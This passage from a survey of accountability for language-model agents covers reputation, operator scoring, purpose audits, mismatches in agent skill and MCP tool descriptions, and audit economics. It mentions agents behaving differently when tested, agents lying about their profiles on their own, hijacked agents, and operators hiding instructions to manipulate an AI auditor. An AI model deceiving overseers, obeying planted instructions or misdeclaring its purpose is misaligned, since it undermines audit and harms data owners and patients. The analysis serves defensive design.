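A costly, unique identity would stop an operator from escaping its agent's record. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this would still not be enough, because the agent behind the name may not stay the same. Their title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct identity states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have long struggled to decide who is responsible in such cases. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation requires and argue that language-model agents fail to meet them:

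| Condition | What reputation needs | Why an agent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings apply to the same party | The name stays while the model, instructions and tools change |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | A new prompt or model update can change the agent's conduct |
| Repeated interaction | The same parties meet again | A different configuration may appear each time |
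| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Experience doesn't change the model, and an operator can erase its notes |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct | An agent may behave differently when tested |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | The agent feels no loss and may carry no lesson into its next session |
| Costly identity | A fresh start is expensive | A new copy costs almost nothing |
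| Social learning | Others learn from a punishment | Each agent works within its own context |

For observability, they cite a result from evolutionary biology. People help strangers for the sake of their own reputation only if q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the other person's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, people help only if they know the reputations of more than a quarter of those they meet.

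An agent also keeps its reputation score, like its credential, when its model changes, so an operator can exploit a good record without taking a new name. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. They would instead tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitor its conduct and stop it automatically when it departs from its specification.

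The conclusion is too strong in places. A bad score can be useful even if the agent never learns from it, because customers can avoid the agent. Hu and colleagues reply that the operator can start an identical copy in seconds. That is true where new identities are easy to create, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent can suffer or remember. They also acknowledge that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, worked, which they attribute to persistent identities and stable configurations. This suggests that reputation can work for language-model agents if someone supplies those conditions.

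### Scoring the operator instead

The company that operates an agent usually outlasts it, remembers a fine, loses money when customers leave, and can learn from a competitor's punishment. If a data owner attaches the reputation score to the company, replacing the agent does not erase the record.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, but they expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents. For example, a drug company's agent might hire a search agent, which hires a third firm's agent to summarise the results. If a patient's record then leaks, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they did not understand or control. In the extreme case, nobody is responsible, for instance because an agent pays for its own servers or keeps running after its operator abandons it. Hu and colleagues believe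 the web is moving in this direction.

For access to data, the argument for relying on the operator seems stronger. A data owner can limit an agent with no accountable operator to public records. When agents pass a record along a chain, the owner can hold the first company to receive it contractually responsible for everyone its agents pass it to, which gives that company a reason to choose its partners carefully. Hu and colleagues themselves explain that reputation works for corporations because the people behind them lose money or jobs when it is damaged, and the same is true of the people behind most agents.

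An operator's score is also more useful than an agent's for judging a declared purpose, since the operator usually decides what to do with the data. The operator's score is less informative about competence, which can vary between a firm's agents and their configurations.

Someone who has ruined one company's reputation can register another company. This takes more time and money than creating a blockchain address, but may still cost little compared with the value of a large set of patient records. Checking who owns and directs the new company would make this harder. A data owner could also demand a deposit from companies without a track record. Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make false identities unprofitable, but object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, a distinction that matters little to a hospital that wants to protect its patients.

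## Auditing conduct against declared purpose

A deposit or a company's reputation protects patients' data only if someone can show that the company misused the data. An auditor examines an operator's records or conduct after the event and compares them with what its agent declared. This requires a record of what the operator received, evidence of what it did with the data, and a test of whether that conduct fits the declared purpose. AIngram's access log provides the record, but the evidence and the test are much harder to obtain.

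### Agents that must justify their actions

*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which agents can use data without having their permissions checked first, but an authority may later ask them to justify what they did.

Suppose Alice writes a review of a new product and allows Bob to print it once a related document, such as the press release, exists. Nothing stops Bob from printing it early. But if an auditor learns that he printed it, Bob has to supply a formal, computer-checkable proof that he had permission, using only messages he received and conditions he logged at the time. Bob may rely on Alice's message without asking whether she had the right to send it, because that is her responsibility. The auditor can then question Alice, and then anyone whose messages she relied on.

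Logging protects honest agents. If a permission holds only from 4:00 to 4:30 p.m., an agent that kept no certified record of the time can't show later that it acted within those limits. Cederquist and colleagues show that an agent passes every audit if it checks its permission before each action and logs the conditions. They can't guarantee that a dishonest agent will fail an audit, because the auditor can only ask about actions that someone observed. Their logic also has no way to represent purpose.

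Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, make the justification part of the action. An agent that wants to process a hospital's data attaches statements, its own and other agents', to the action. The action is permissible if:

- the statements together are consistent with the rules they contain;
- the agents named as authors really made them;
- they include an agreement that is currently in force, such as a consortium's rules for sharing data.

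An auditor doesn't need to know everything agents have said elsewhere. Esterhuyse and colleagues also prove that new statements can't make a permitted action impermissible while its agreement remains in force, so an agent doesn't have to worry that a later auditor will judge the action differently.

They tested the design by rebuilding the functions of Brane, a system for processing medical data. In one scenario, an analyst wants to count the patients in a hospital's file, and another organisation offers to run the program. That organisation can justify running it only with the hospital's authorisation. If it runs the program without authorisation, the violation is visible in the log.

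Like signed declarations, these checks prove that someone made a statement, but not that it is true. The log also records only what happens inside the system, so it would miss a copy that the recipient makes afterwards.

### When an action is for a purpose

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose.

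Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-ray images. He X-rays a patient and sends the record to his practice. US health privacy rules (HIPAA) allow this for treatment, and the physician says he needed the test for a diagnosis. But he also profits from the referral, so the hospital's auditor wants to know whether he really sent the record for treatment.

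To decide whether a physician's referral was for treatment, Tschantz and colleagues ask whether it was redundant, meaning that the physician's other actions would have achieved the goal without it. Asking whether the referral was necessary would be too strict. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, the physician doesn't need to choose the first one, but sending that specialist the record is still for treatment. The action doesn't have to succeed either, since a test that finds nothing can still be for diagnosis.

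To apply this idea, the auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. It also gives each action a score, r, for how well it serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. A plan σ specifies one action for every state, and its value from state q is

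> V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ × Σ P(q′) × V(σ, q′)

where P(q′) is the probability that the chosen action leads to state q′, and the sum covers all possible next states. An action is for treatment if it belongs to a plan that maximises this value when r measures the quality of treatment. If several plans are equally good, the method discards any that contain superfluous actions, such as sending the record after the diagnosis.

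In the example, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the physician can reach a diagnosis only by sending the record to his practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. An immediate diagnosis from a clear image scores 12. Sending the record first would delay that diagnosis and, if γ is set to 0.9 for illustration, reduce its score to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The best plan for treatment is therefore to send the record only when the image is unclear.

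The auditor then compares the log with everything that a physician following a best plan might have done:

| Logged actions | Consistent with a best plan for treatment? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Take a clear X-ray, send the record, diagnose | No | Violation |
| Take an unclear X-ray, send the record, diagnose | Yes | Inconclusive |

An algorithm can make this comparison. It first looks for actions that are no better than doing nothing. It then calculates the best possible value twice, once with a free choice of actions and once with the logged actions required. In the first case in the table, requiring the referral lowers the value from 12 to 10.8, so no best plan for treatment includes the referral. If the log is incomplete, the auditor has to consider every sequence of actions that could have produced it. A log that doesn't show whether the X-ray was clear couldn't prove a violation in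 this case.

### Conduct that fits two purposes

In the inconclusive case, the physician may have cared only about money. If the purpose is profit and each referral scores 9, sending the unclear X-ray is also the best choice. Because the log is the same for both motives, the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed such a rule, but note that such a physician is at least doing the right thing, perhaps for the wrong reason.

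A longer record can sometimes distinguish the two motives. Tschantz and colleagues write that the same plan is best for both purposes, but by their own scores a physician who cares only about profit would send clear X-rays too. Over 100 patients, this would produce about 90 needless referrals. A profit-driven physician who was careful to send only the unclear ones would still escape notice.

The meaning of the test also depends on whether a rule permits only one purpose or prohibits one:

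| Rule | Conduct fits no best plan for the named purpose | Conduct fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | Compliance | Inconclusive |

AIngram's marketing opt-out is a rule of the second type, so this test can show that an agent wasn't marketing, but not that it was. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on conduct that fits the forbidden purpose and none of the permitted ones. For instance, an agent that extracts only doctors' names and e-mail addresses from drug-safety records is probably not studying side effects.

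An agent with a mixed purpose is harder still to judge. In another example from Tschantz and colleagues, a man has a business meeting in New York and a lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. He wouldn't have taken either flight for one event alone, so by the simplest test each flight is for both purposes. But it would seem odd for the conference to pay for his flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. A drug company that uses one search for both safety research and a sales campaign raises the same difficulty.

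The method also assumes that people plan perfectly. A language-model agent that fetches the same record twice by mistake has taken a redundant action, so the test would report a violation even if the agent had declared its purpose honestly. Someone also has to build the model, which is feasible for a physician with a handful of choices but much harder for an agent that can search, write and call other agents in any order. Tschantz and colleagues later extended the account from actions to the use of information in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013).

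*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) avoids some of this modelling by defining a purpose as a fixed sequence of tasks and checking each step as it happens. In its example, staff at a company that wants to find jobs for students must first interview a student, may open the student's academic record only with consent, and must then search for and propose jobs. This works best for routine office processes, though an employee could still complete every step and keep a copy of the record.

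Because hidden motives are hard to prove, Tschantz and colleagues see a good case for rules against conflicts of interest. A hospital can forbid referrals to a physician's own practice, or require a second opinion, without establishing what the physician was thinking. Similarly, a data owner could require a drug company to keep its research agents and data separate from its marketing department, since an auditor can check that separation much more easily than a purpose.

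### Evidence of what happened to the data

Access logs are the easiest evidence to collect. They show which records an agent received and when, and unusual patterns can justify a closer look. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier method that flags a request if it differs from previous requests for the same declared purpose. A research agent that suddenly downloads every record about a rival's drug would stand out. But the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a new study, and if an agent misuses data from the start, the misuse becomes part of its normal pattern.

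Behaviour outside the log can also be informative, as when a browser update exposed an agent on a telephone company's site. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that companies monitor their agents' network and file activity and raise an alarm if it doesn't fit the declared purpose of the software in use. An operator can monitor its own agents this way, but a data owner normally can't see inside the operator's systems.

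To look there, the auditor has to inspect the operator. The auditor can search the operator's databases for copies, read the agents' prompts and compare mailing lists with the records delivered. Prompts are probably the best evidence of purpose, because the purpose is explicit in an instruction such as "write a sales brochure". But inspections are expensive, and the data owner needs a contractual or legal right to inspect. An operator with advance warning can also delete files or hide the relevant system.

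Data owners can also mark their records so that they can detect misuse. The owner of a contact list can add an invented person to each recipient's copy, with an e-mail address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at that address, the owner knows whose copy the address came from. SiteAdvisor used a similar method when it entered a different address in every website's form.

The owner of a text such as the drug-safety record can vary harmless wording. Two versions of a phrase in each of six places give 2⁶ = 64 different copies, enough for each of the 50 agents in Johnson's test to receive its own. If the text later appears in an advertisement, the wording identifies the copy. The owner should not change doses or other medical facts, because a false one could harm a patient.

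An agent can remove marks by rewriting the text, and two recipients can find them by comparing copies. A mark also shows whose copy leaked, but not whether the recipient sold it, lent it to a contractor or had it stolen. And if a company uses the records only to decide which doctors its sales staff should visit, the text never resurfaces, so nobody can check it for marks.

### What agent tools declare and what their code does

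Software is easier to audit when its code is open to inspection. Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for a particular task. They also use tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects language models to outside programs. The agent relies on a written description to decide whether to use a skill or tool.

Several studies have compared such descriptions with the software. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied MCP tools. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for security-related behaviour that skills don't disclose. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, covered almost an entire public registry. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do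 Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions within skills. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether skills use personal data in ways that fit their stated purpose and context.

| Study | Sample | What counts as a mismatch | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills with code | Security-related behaviour beyond the description | 9.4% |
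| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers | Wrong or vague description, or an undeclared side effect | 9.9% of tools, 35% of servers |
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | 563 skills that handle personal data | Use of data that doesn't fit the purpose or context | 54.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | 575 skills | Conflicts among documents, code and requirements | 67.4% of skills from GitHub, 64.4% from a benchmark |
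| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills | Any capability declared but missing, or present but undeclared | 80% |

The rates range from 9% to 80% largely because the studies count different things. He and colleagues put a further 24.3% of skills in a separate category because the skills' descriptions were merely less detailed than the code. They accept a description that promises a summary report without naming the file. Wu and colleagues count every difference across 29 capabilities, including permissions that a skill declares but never uses. Their total rises to 91% if they count each skill separately and include differences that fit none of their categories.

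The figure from Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues comes closest to measuring false declared purpose. One skill in their sample is described as letting users talk to their Apple health data, but its instructions send health questions to an outside company that the description doesn't mention. The advertised feature works, so a user may never notice. The study's standard is also the broadest, because a use of data can fail it even when the description openly states that use.

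Most mismatches are probably mistakes. Of the mismatches they classified, Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% to developers' oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. They classified them with software that relied partly on a language model, so the exact split is uncertain. In the tools Shi and colleagues studied, the most common fault was a description that promised too much (35.4% of cases). Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, matter most to a data owner and made up about a quarter of the mismatches.

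A mismatch in a skill doesn't always cause trouble when an agent uses it. Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks around real contradictions and ran them with three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by following the faulty instruction in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Repairing the skill helped Haiku most and DeepSeek hardly at all. But the study measures whether the agent completes its task, and it mostly excludes undeclared capabilities, which it considers typically harmless. A skill can complete its task while secretly sending a patient's data elsewhere, so these results offer little reassurance about privacy.

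The audited code is also public, an advantage that AIngram's contributors lack. However, the code doesn't show what an operator's staff do with the results. The studies are therefore good evidence that descriptions of agent software are often wrong, but they can't measure how often operators lie about purpose.

### Language models as auditors

All five teams used language models for at least part of the work, since nobody can read tens of thousands of packages by hand. The models' mistakes depend partly on how the auditor asks the question. Shi and colleagues tested three ways of asking on 400 tools that people had checked:

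| Question to the model | Share of its accusations that were correct | Share of mismatches it found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description match the code? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Is there a mismatch? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, plus a third prompt to settle disagreements | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The model missed too many mismatches with the first question and raised too many false alarms with the second. The combined method largely corrects both problems, but its 97.5% detection rate is probably too high for the whole collection. Half of the 400 tools in the sample were ones the checker had flagged, although it flagged only 11% of all tools with usable descriptions. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample had a mismatch. If the same share holds for the roughly 15,100 unflagged tools in the collection, the checker missed about 380 mismatches and found about 1,830, or 83% of the total. This estimate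 is rough because it depends on those five tools. The checker used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

He and colleagues had people review all 4,556 skills. Their checker found 96.5% of the mismatches, and 84.8% of the skills it flagged did have one. It relied partly on ordinary program analysis, which traces how data move through the code. In a test on 300 skills, it found 94.7% of mismatches with this analysis and 79.0% without it.

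Judging whether a use of data is appropriate is harder than spotting an undeclared network connection. The checker by Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues agreed with human reviewers on 83.2% of the uses of data they could judge. This sounds good, but most uses are acceptable, so two judges who almost always answer "acceptable" will often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

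> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74% of the uses. The researchers call the agreement substantial for a question on which experts themselves differ, but 0.35 is only "fair" on a common scale. Agreement at this level is too weak a basis for punishing an operator without human review.

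An operator that knows a language model will audit it can also write text to manipulate that model. Wu and colleagues describe a real skill whose description file contains an instruction for agents to use it for every question a user asks. An operator could similarly hide an instruction in its logs for the auditing model to report that everything is in order. The auditor should therefore treat the operator's text only as evidence and use ordinary code for any check that doesn't need a language model's judgement.

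### How many misuses an audit catches

Even a good test catches little if the auditor rarely applies it. The figures in the rest of this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose an auditor examines 5% of deliveries, chosen at random, and detects misuse in 60% of the cases where it occurred. Each misuse then has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of discovery. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching an agent at least once in n misuses is

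> 1 − 0.97ⁿ

The auditor has about a 46% chance of catching an agent that commits 20 misuses. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to examine about 23% of deliveries.

The calculation assumes that the auditor gets a fresh chance with every misuse. But an operator that hides one misuse well can probably hide the next in the same way. Suppose the auditor can always detect misuse by 60% of dishonest operators and never by the other 40%. The chance of catching a randomly chosen one is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ):

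| Misuses | Independent chances | Some operators can always hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 46% | 38% |
| 50 | 78% | 55% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, no number of audits of the same type can raise the figure above 60%. Adding a different source of evidence, such as marked records, would help the auditor more than repeating the inspection. Correlation can also help the auditor. If an operator copies every record into one marketing database, a single successful inspection may uncover all of that operator's misuses.

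### False accusations

When few agents lie, most accusations can be wrong even if the audit is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of 1,000 agents lie about their purpose. An audit flags 90% of the liars and 5% of the honest agents:

| | Liars | Honest agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the audit | 18 | 49 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged agents, or about 27%, are liars. In general, if m is the share of agents that lie, s the share of liars the audit flags and f the share of honest agents it flags, then

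> share of accusations that are correct = s × m / (s × m + f × (1 − m))

If 20% of the agents lied, the same audit would be correct about 82% of the time. An auditor can get a similar effect by starting with suspicious agents, such as those whose marked records have surfaced, instead of testing everyone.

Reducing false alarms also helps. If the audit flagged only 1% of honest agents, about 65% of its accusations would be correct. Auditing the 67 flagged agents again, with the original error rates, would leave about 16 liars and two or three honest agents. A second audit helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same language model again on the same log would probably repeat many of them, while a human inspector with access to the operator's systems might not.

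A flag therefore justifies a closer look at an agent but is weak grounds for excluding it. A system that turns findings into reputation scores should record whether anyone has confirmed each finding.

### Who audits, and what the auditor sees

An auditor that depends on the operator for its income has a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe had with the websites it certified. A competitor has a reason to be harsh. Cederquist and colleagues allow the authority to be a group of ordinary agents, but the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that rivals make poor judges. Data owners should probably pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random. The operator should not be able to choose the auditor or veto the findings.

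The evidence should be independent of the operator too. If the operator writes the only log of its conduct, even an honest auditor may confirm a false account. A delivery record held by the data owner, or a mark the operator doesn't know about, is harder to manipulate.

Audits also expose private information, often about people who are not under suspicion. The prompts that reveal an agent's purpose may contain users' questions about their own illnesses. Even a justification can be sensitive. Esterhuyse and colleagues give the example of a company that has to prove a patient consented to the processing of a file named "cancer_patient_55". In their hospital scenario, the partner organisation has to learn which people are patients before it can be sure that it has enough consent, and the hospital has no technical way to stop the partner from passing this information on.

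They discuss three remedies. The hospital could replace the individual consents with a single statement that consent is sufficient, but an auditor could no longer check the details. A trusted third party, or a program on protected hardware, could examine the details and report only the result. The hospital could also use a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond that result. The protected program seems the most practical for routine checks with clear rules, but an inspector who must judge purpose will often need to read the material. Such inspectors should see only what the case requires and have their own duty of secrecy.

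By the time an auditor finds misuse, the recipient already has the data. Tschantz and colleagues mention hospitals that accept this risk. They let physicians open any patient's record, because refusing access in an emergency could be dangerous, and check for abuse afterwards. An agent that subscribes to a knowledge base rarely needs a record that urgently, so the knowledge base's contributors can require more checks before a sensitive record is released and use audits mainly to decide who receives the next one.

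## Combining checks, penalties and access limits

An audit that catches few lies can still keep operators honest if each lie gains them little or costs them a lot. Let g be what an operator gains from a false declaration, p the chance that someone catches it, and L what the operator then loses. Lying doesn't pay an operator that weighs these numbers if

> p × L ≥ g

L includes fines, damages, a forfeited stake and lost business. The operator usually keeps g even when caught, because it has already used the data.

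In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time. The condition is the simplest case of this idea, in which the operator cares only about average gains and losses.

Suppose a false declaration gets a marketing agent a batch of drug-safety records worth $200, with a 5% chance of discovery. L must then be at least $200 / 0.05 = $4,000. If the operator stands to lose only a $1,000 stake, its average loss is $50 and the lie pays. The table shows four ways to change this:

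| Situation | p | L | g | p × L | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | $1,000 | $200 | $50 | Yes |
| Larger penalty | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | $200 | No |
| Better detection | 20% | $1,000 | $200 | $200 | No |
| Less to gain | 5% | $1,000 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Better detection and less to gain | 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $100 | No |

In the last four rows, an operator who lies just breaks even, so a careful data owner would leave a margin. The mechanisms for checking agents affect different parts of the condition. Audits and marked records raise p. Stakes raise L, as do credentials that identify a company the owner can sue. Limits on access lower g.

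### Why not simply raise the penalty?

Detection costs money, while a fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it. Becker therefore concludes that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very harshly. But he also cites studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his theory means they like taking risks. A cautious company might respond more to a rare but ruinous penalty. Crime figures from the 1960s are weak evidence about how risk-taking or cautious operators would behave.

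Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model people who misstate their circumstances to get benefits or credit. In their model, a higher penalty never makes the outcome worse. This depends on an assumption that audits never punish anyone who told the truth. If an audit wrongly punishes honest operators with probability f, honesty has a cost too, and the condition becomes

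> (p − f) × L ≥ g

If checks catch 5% of liars and wrongly penalize 1% of honest operators, the penalty needed to deter a $200 lie is $5,000, up from $4,000 with no wrongful penalties. Each honest operator then loses $50 on average. If honest operators are penalized as often as liars, no penalty can deter lying.

Harsh penalties can also hurt whoever imposes them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that fines staff heavily for looking at patients' records without good reason. The fines may make staff fearful, and they may work less well as a result.

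### Operators and agents that penalties don't deter

L includes only losses the operator can't escape. If a company has $500 in assets and can close, a $4,000 fine deters it no more than a $500 fine would, so deterring the $200 lie requires a 40% chance of discovery. A stake avoids this problem because the operator has already handed over the money.

Penalties also do little about mistakes, because someone who misunderstands a form isn't comparing gains with fines. A clearer form would help more.

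When an outsider hijacks an agent, the outsider gets g and the operator bears L. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. The penalty gives the operator a reason to secure its agent but doesn't deter the attacker.

An agent might also declare a false profile on its own initiative because doing so helps it finish a task. The agent doesn't pay the fine and may never compare it with the benefit of a false declaration. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, agents made false declarations about as often whether or not their neighbours could see how truthful they had been. In such cases, a penalty can work only through the operator, who can change the agent's instructions or stop it from editing its own profile.

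### Paying to check only some declarations

Checking every declaration is expensive and often unnecessary. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who can learn a firm's earnings only through a paid audit. If a firm that promised to repay $110 does so, no audit is needed. If it reports that it earned too little to repay, an auditor checks its books, and the investor takes what the contract allows. A firm that earned $150 therefore can't profit by reporting $60.

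The contract works because every unaudited report leads to the same payment. If some unaudited reports led to smaller payments, the firm would submit one of those reports regardless of what it had earned. Townsend explains insurance excesses in a similar way. Customers bear small losses themselves, so the insurer only has to verify large claims.

For access to data, this means that an agent should get the same records whatever it declares, unless someone may check the declaration. AIngram, as Johnson describes it, does the opposite by giving more records to an agent that declares level 5 without evidence than to one that declares level 1. An agent that declares level 1 or "marketing" hardly needs a check, because declaring either falsely would only lose it records, so the owner can save its money for checking the claims that open sensitive records.

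The owner can check only some of those claims. Townsend shows that checking a random selection of the costly reports can be better than checking all of them, because the threat of a check can keep people honest at a lower cost. He assumes that every check reveals the truth, but real inspections may miss some lies. If an inspection detects only 60% of lies, an owner that needs a 20% chance of catching a lie has to inspect a third of the agents.

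Das and colleagues' model shows how the checking rate should depend on the claim. To deter a lie completely, the chance of an accurate audit must be at least

> p = extra value of the false claim / penalty

Suppose an agent fit only for level 1 could gain $80 by declaring level 3 and $200 by declaring level 5. With a $1,000 penalty, the owner must audit 8% of level 3 claims and 20% of level 5 claims to cancel the expected gain from lying. The owner can publish these rates in advance. Under Das and colleagues' assumptions, the owner gains nothing by adjusting them after seeing how many agents make each claim. One of those assumptions is that no single agent noticeably changes the overall pattern of reports.

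### Where to send a single inspector

The owner may not have the resources to check as often as it wants. In Blocki and colleagues' audit game, a defender can inspect only one of several targets. The defender announces the penalty and the probability of inspecting each target, and an adversary then attacks the most attractive one. The method doesn't depend on keeping this policy secret, because the adversary still doesn't know which target the defender will inspect.

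This example simplifies their model. An operator has received three sets of records, which it could misuse for gains of $900, $600 and $100. The inspector can examine one set a month and always detects misuse in that set. The penalty is $1,000.

| Set | Gain from misuse | Net gain if the inspector chooses evenly | Better inspection rate | Net gain at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $567 | 65% | $250 |
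| B | $600 | $267 | 35% | $250 |
| C | $100 | −$233 | 0% | $100 |

The better inspection rates make A and B equally tempting and leave C uninspected, since it is still the least attractive target. They cut the operator's best net gain from $567 to $250 without adding inspections, but misuse still pays. To deter all misuse, the owner would have to raise the penalty to $1,600 and adjust the rates, or raise it to $2,700 if the inspector kept choosing evenly among A, B and C.

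In the full model, the defender minimises its own losses, which may differ from the adversary's gains. If misuse of set C would endanger patients, the inspector should not ignore it just because it earns the operator little. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each examine only certain targets. An accountant, for example, may be able to check a company's payments but not its servers.

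### When only some lies are possible

Credentials and attestation make some lies impossible, and this can change which rule works best. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies decisions in which the messages people can send depend on who they really are.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, give a simple example adapted from theirs. Translated to data access, it might involve two credentials, a "hospital partner" badge and a "university research" badge:

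| Operator | Can get the hospital badge | Can get the university badge |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | Yes |
| University | No | Yes |
| Advertiser | Yes | No |

The data owner wants to admit hospitals and universities but not advertisers. Advertisers can get the hospital badge, so they get in if the owner accepts either badge. Accepting only the university badge keeps them out and still admits hospitals and universities, since both can get it. The owner should therefore choose a credential based on who else could get it, even if its name doesn't describe everyone the owner wants to admit.

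This rule works only if hospitals present themselves as universities. Economists normally rely on the revelation principle, which holds that any result a rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule that makes everyone tell the truth. Green and Laffont identified when the principle still holds if people can tell only some lies, but it fails in this example. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores it by separating the statement from the proof. The hospital truthfully declares that it is a hospital and, under the rule, shows the university badge.

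Ball and Kattwinkel extend the theory to tests that sometimes let false claims through. Their model also covers people who fail a test on purpose, as a good pianist can by playing badly, though a bad pianist can't choose to play well. A data owner can therefore ask agents to prove that they have something, but can't rely on a test that dishonest agents want to fail. Asking an agent to show that it can't write advertisements would be useless, because a marketing agent could deliberately write bad ones.

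A marketing opt-out requires this kind of negative proof. The owner can instead demand something that a pure advertiser lacks, such as an ethics committee's approval for a named study. But a drug company with both a real study and a sales department can supply that approval.

### Giving a liar less to gain

Lowering g helps even when nobody can improve detection or collect a larger penalty. It also limits the damage from mistakes and hijacked agents, which penalties hardly deter.

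The simplest method is to give each agent only the access its task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes permissions that start when a task needs them, end with the task, and cover only certain operations, such as reading particular rows of a database. An agent that delegates work to another agent should pass on only the permissions the second agent needs.

The owner can also answer questions about the records without releasing them, for example by running an approved program in an attested environment. A count of reported side effects might be worth $50 to a sales team that would have gained $200 from the full text. The $1,000 stake and the 5% chance of discovery are then enough, because the expected loss is also $50.

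Suppose the owner instead caps the number of records by splitting the $200 batch into four $50 batches, releasing the next one only after an auditor has had a chance to examine the previous one. If each batch brings a new 5% chance of discovery, the $1,000 stake is again enough. But an operator that can always hide its misuse will collect all four batches, so the cap only slows it down.

Delaying access helps if the data lose value quickly. A sales team may want news about a rival's drug in the first week, while a researcher writing a review can wait a month. The delay also gives the owner time to check the requester. A delay would be a bad choice for safety warnings, which doctors need as soon as possible.

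For the most sensitive records, the system could ask the contributor to approve each new recipient. This works only if such requests are rare. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. They propose that a system's caution depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action. By that standard, the system should ask before releasing a record, because nobody can reliably take it back.

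Finally, an agent's authority can grow as evidence about it accumulates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks if they have, for example, a current safety certificate or a good reputation. In fields such as healthcare, agents would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, with a person's approval. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel the agent's permissions, including any it had passed on.

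This proposal includes no experiments, and it notes that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only easy tasks. Bhatia and Neuman add that a trust score from another company can be worse than no score if it comes without supporting evidence, because the recipient may treat it as a fact.

### What the limits cost legitimate users

A system can prevent every misuse by refusing every request, so a test of access rules should also count the legitimate work they block. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, paired each prohibited use of data with an authorised use that the task required. They set D = 1 if the prohibited use went ahead, A = 1 if the authorised use succeeded, and both to 0 otherwise. The score for each pair is

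> C = (1 − D) × A

A system that allows everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses everything.

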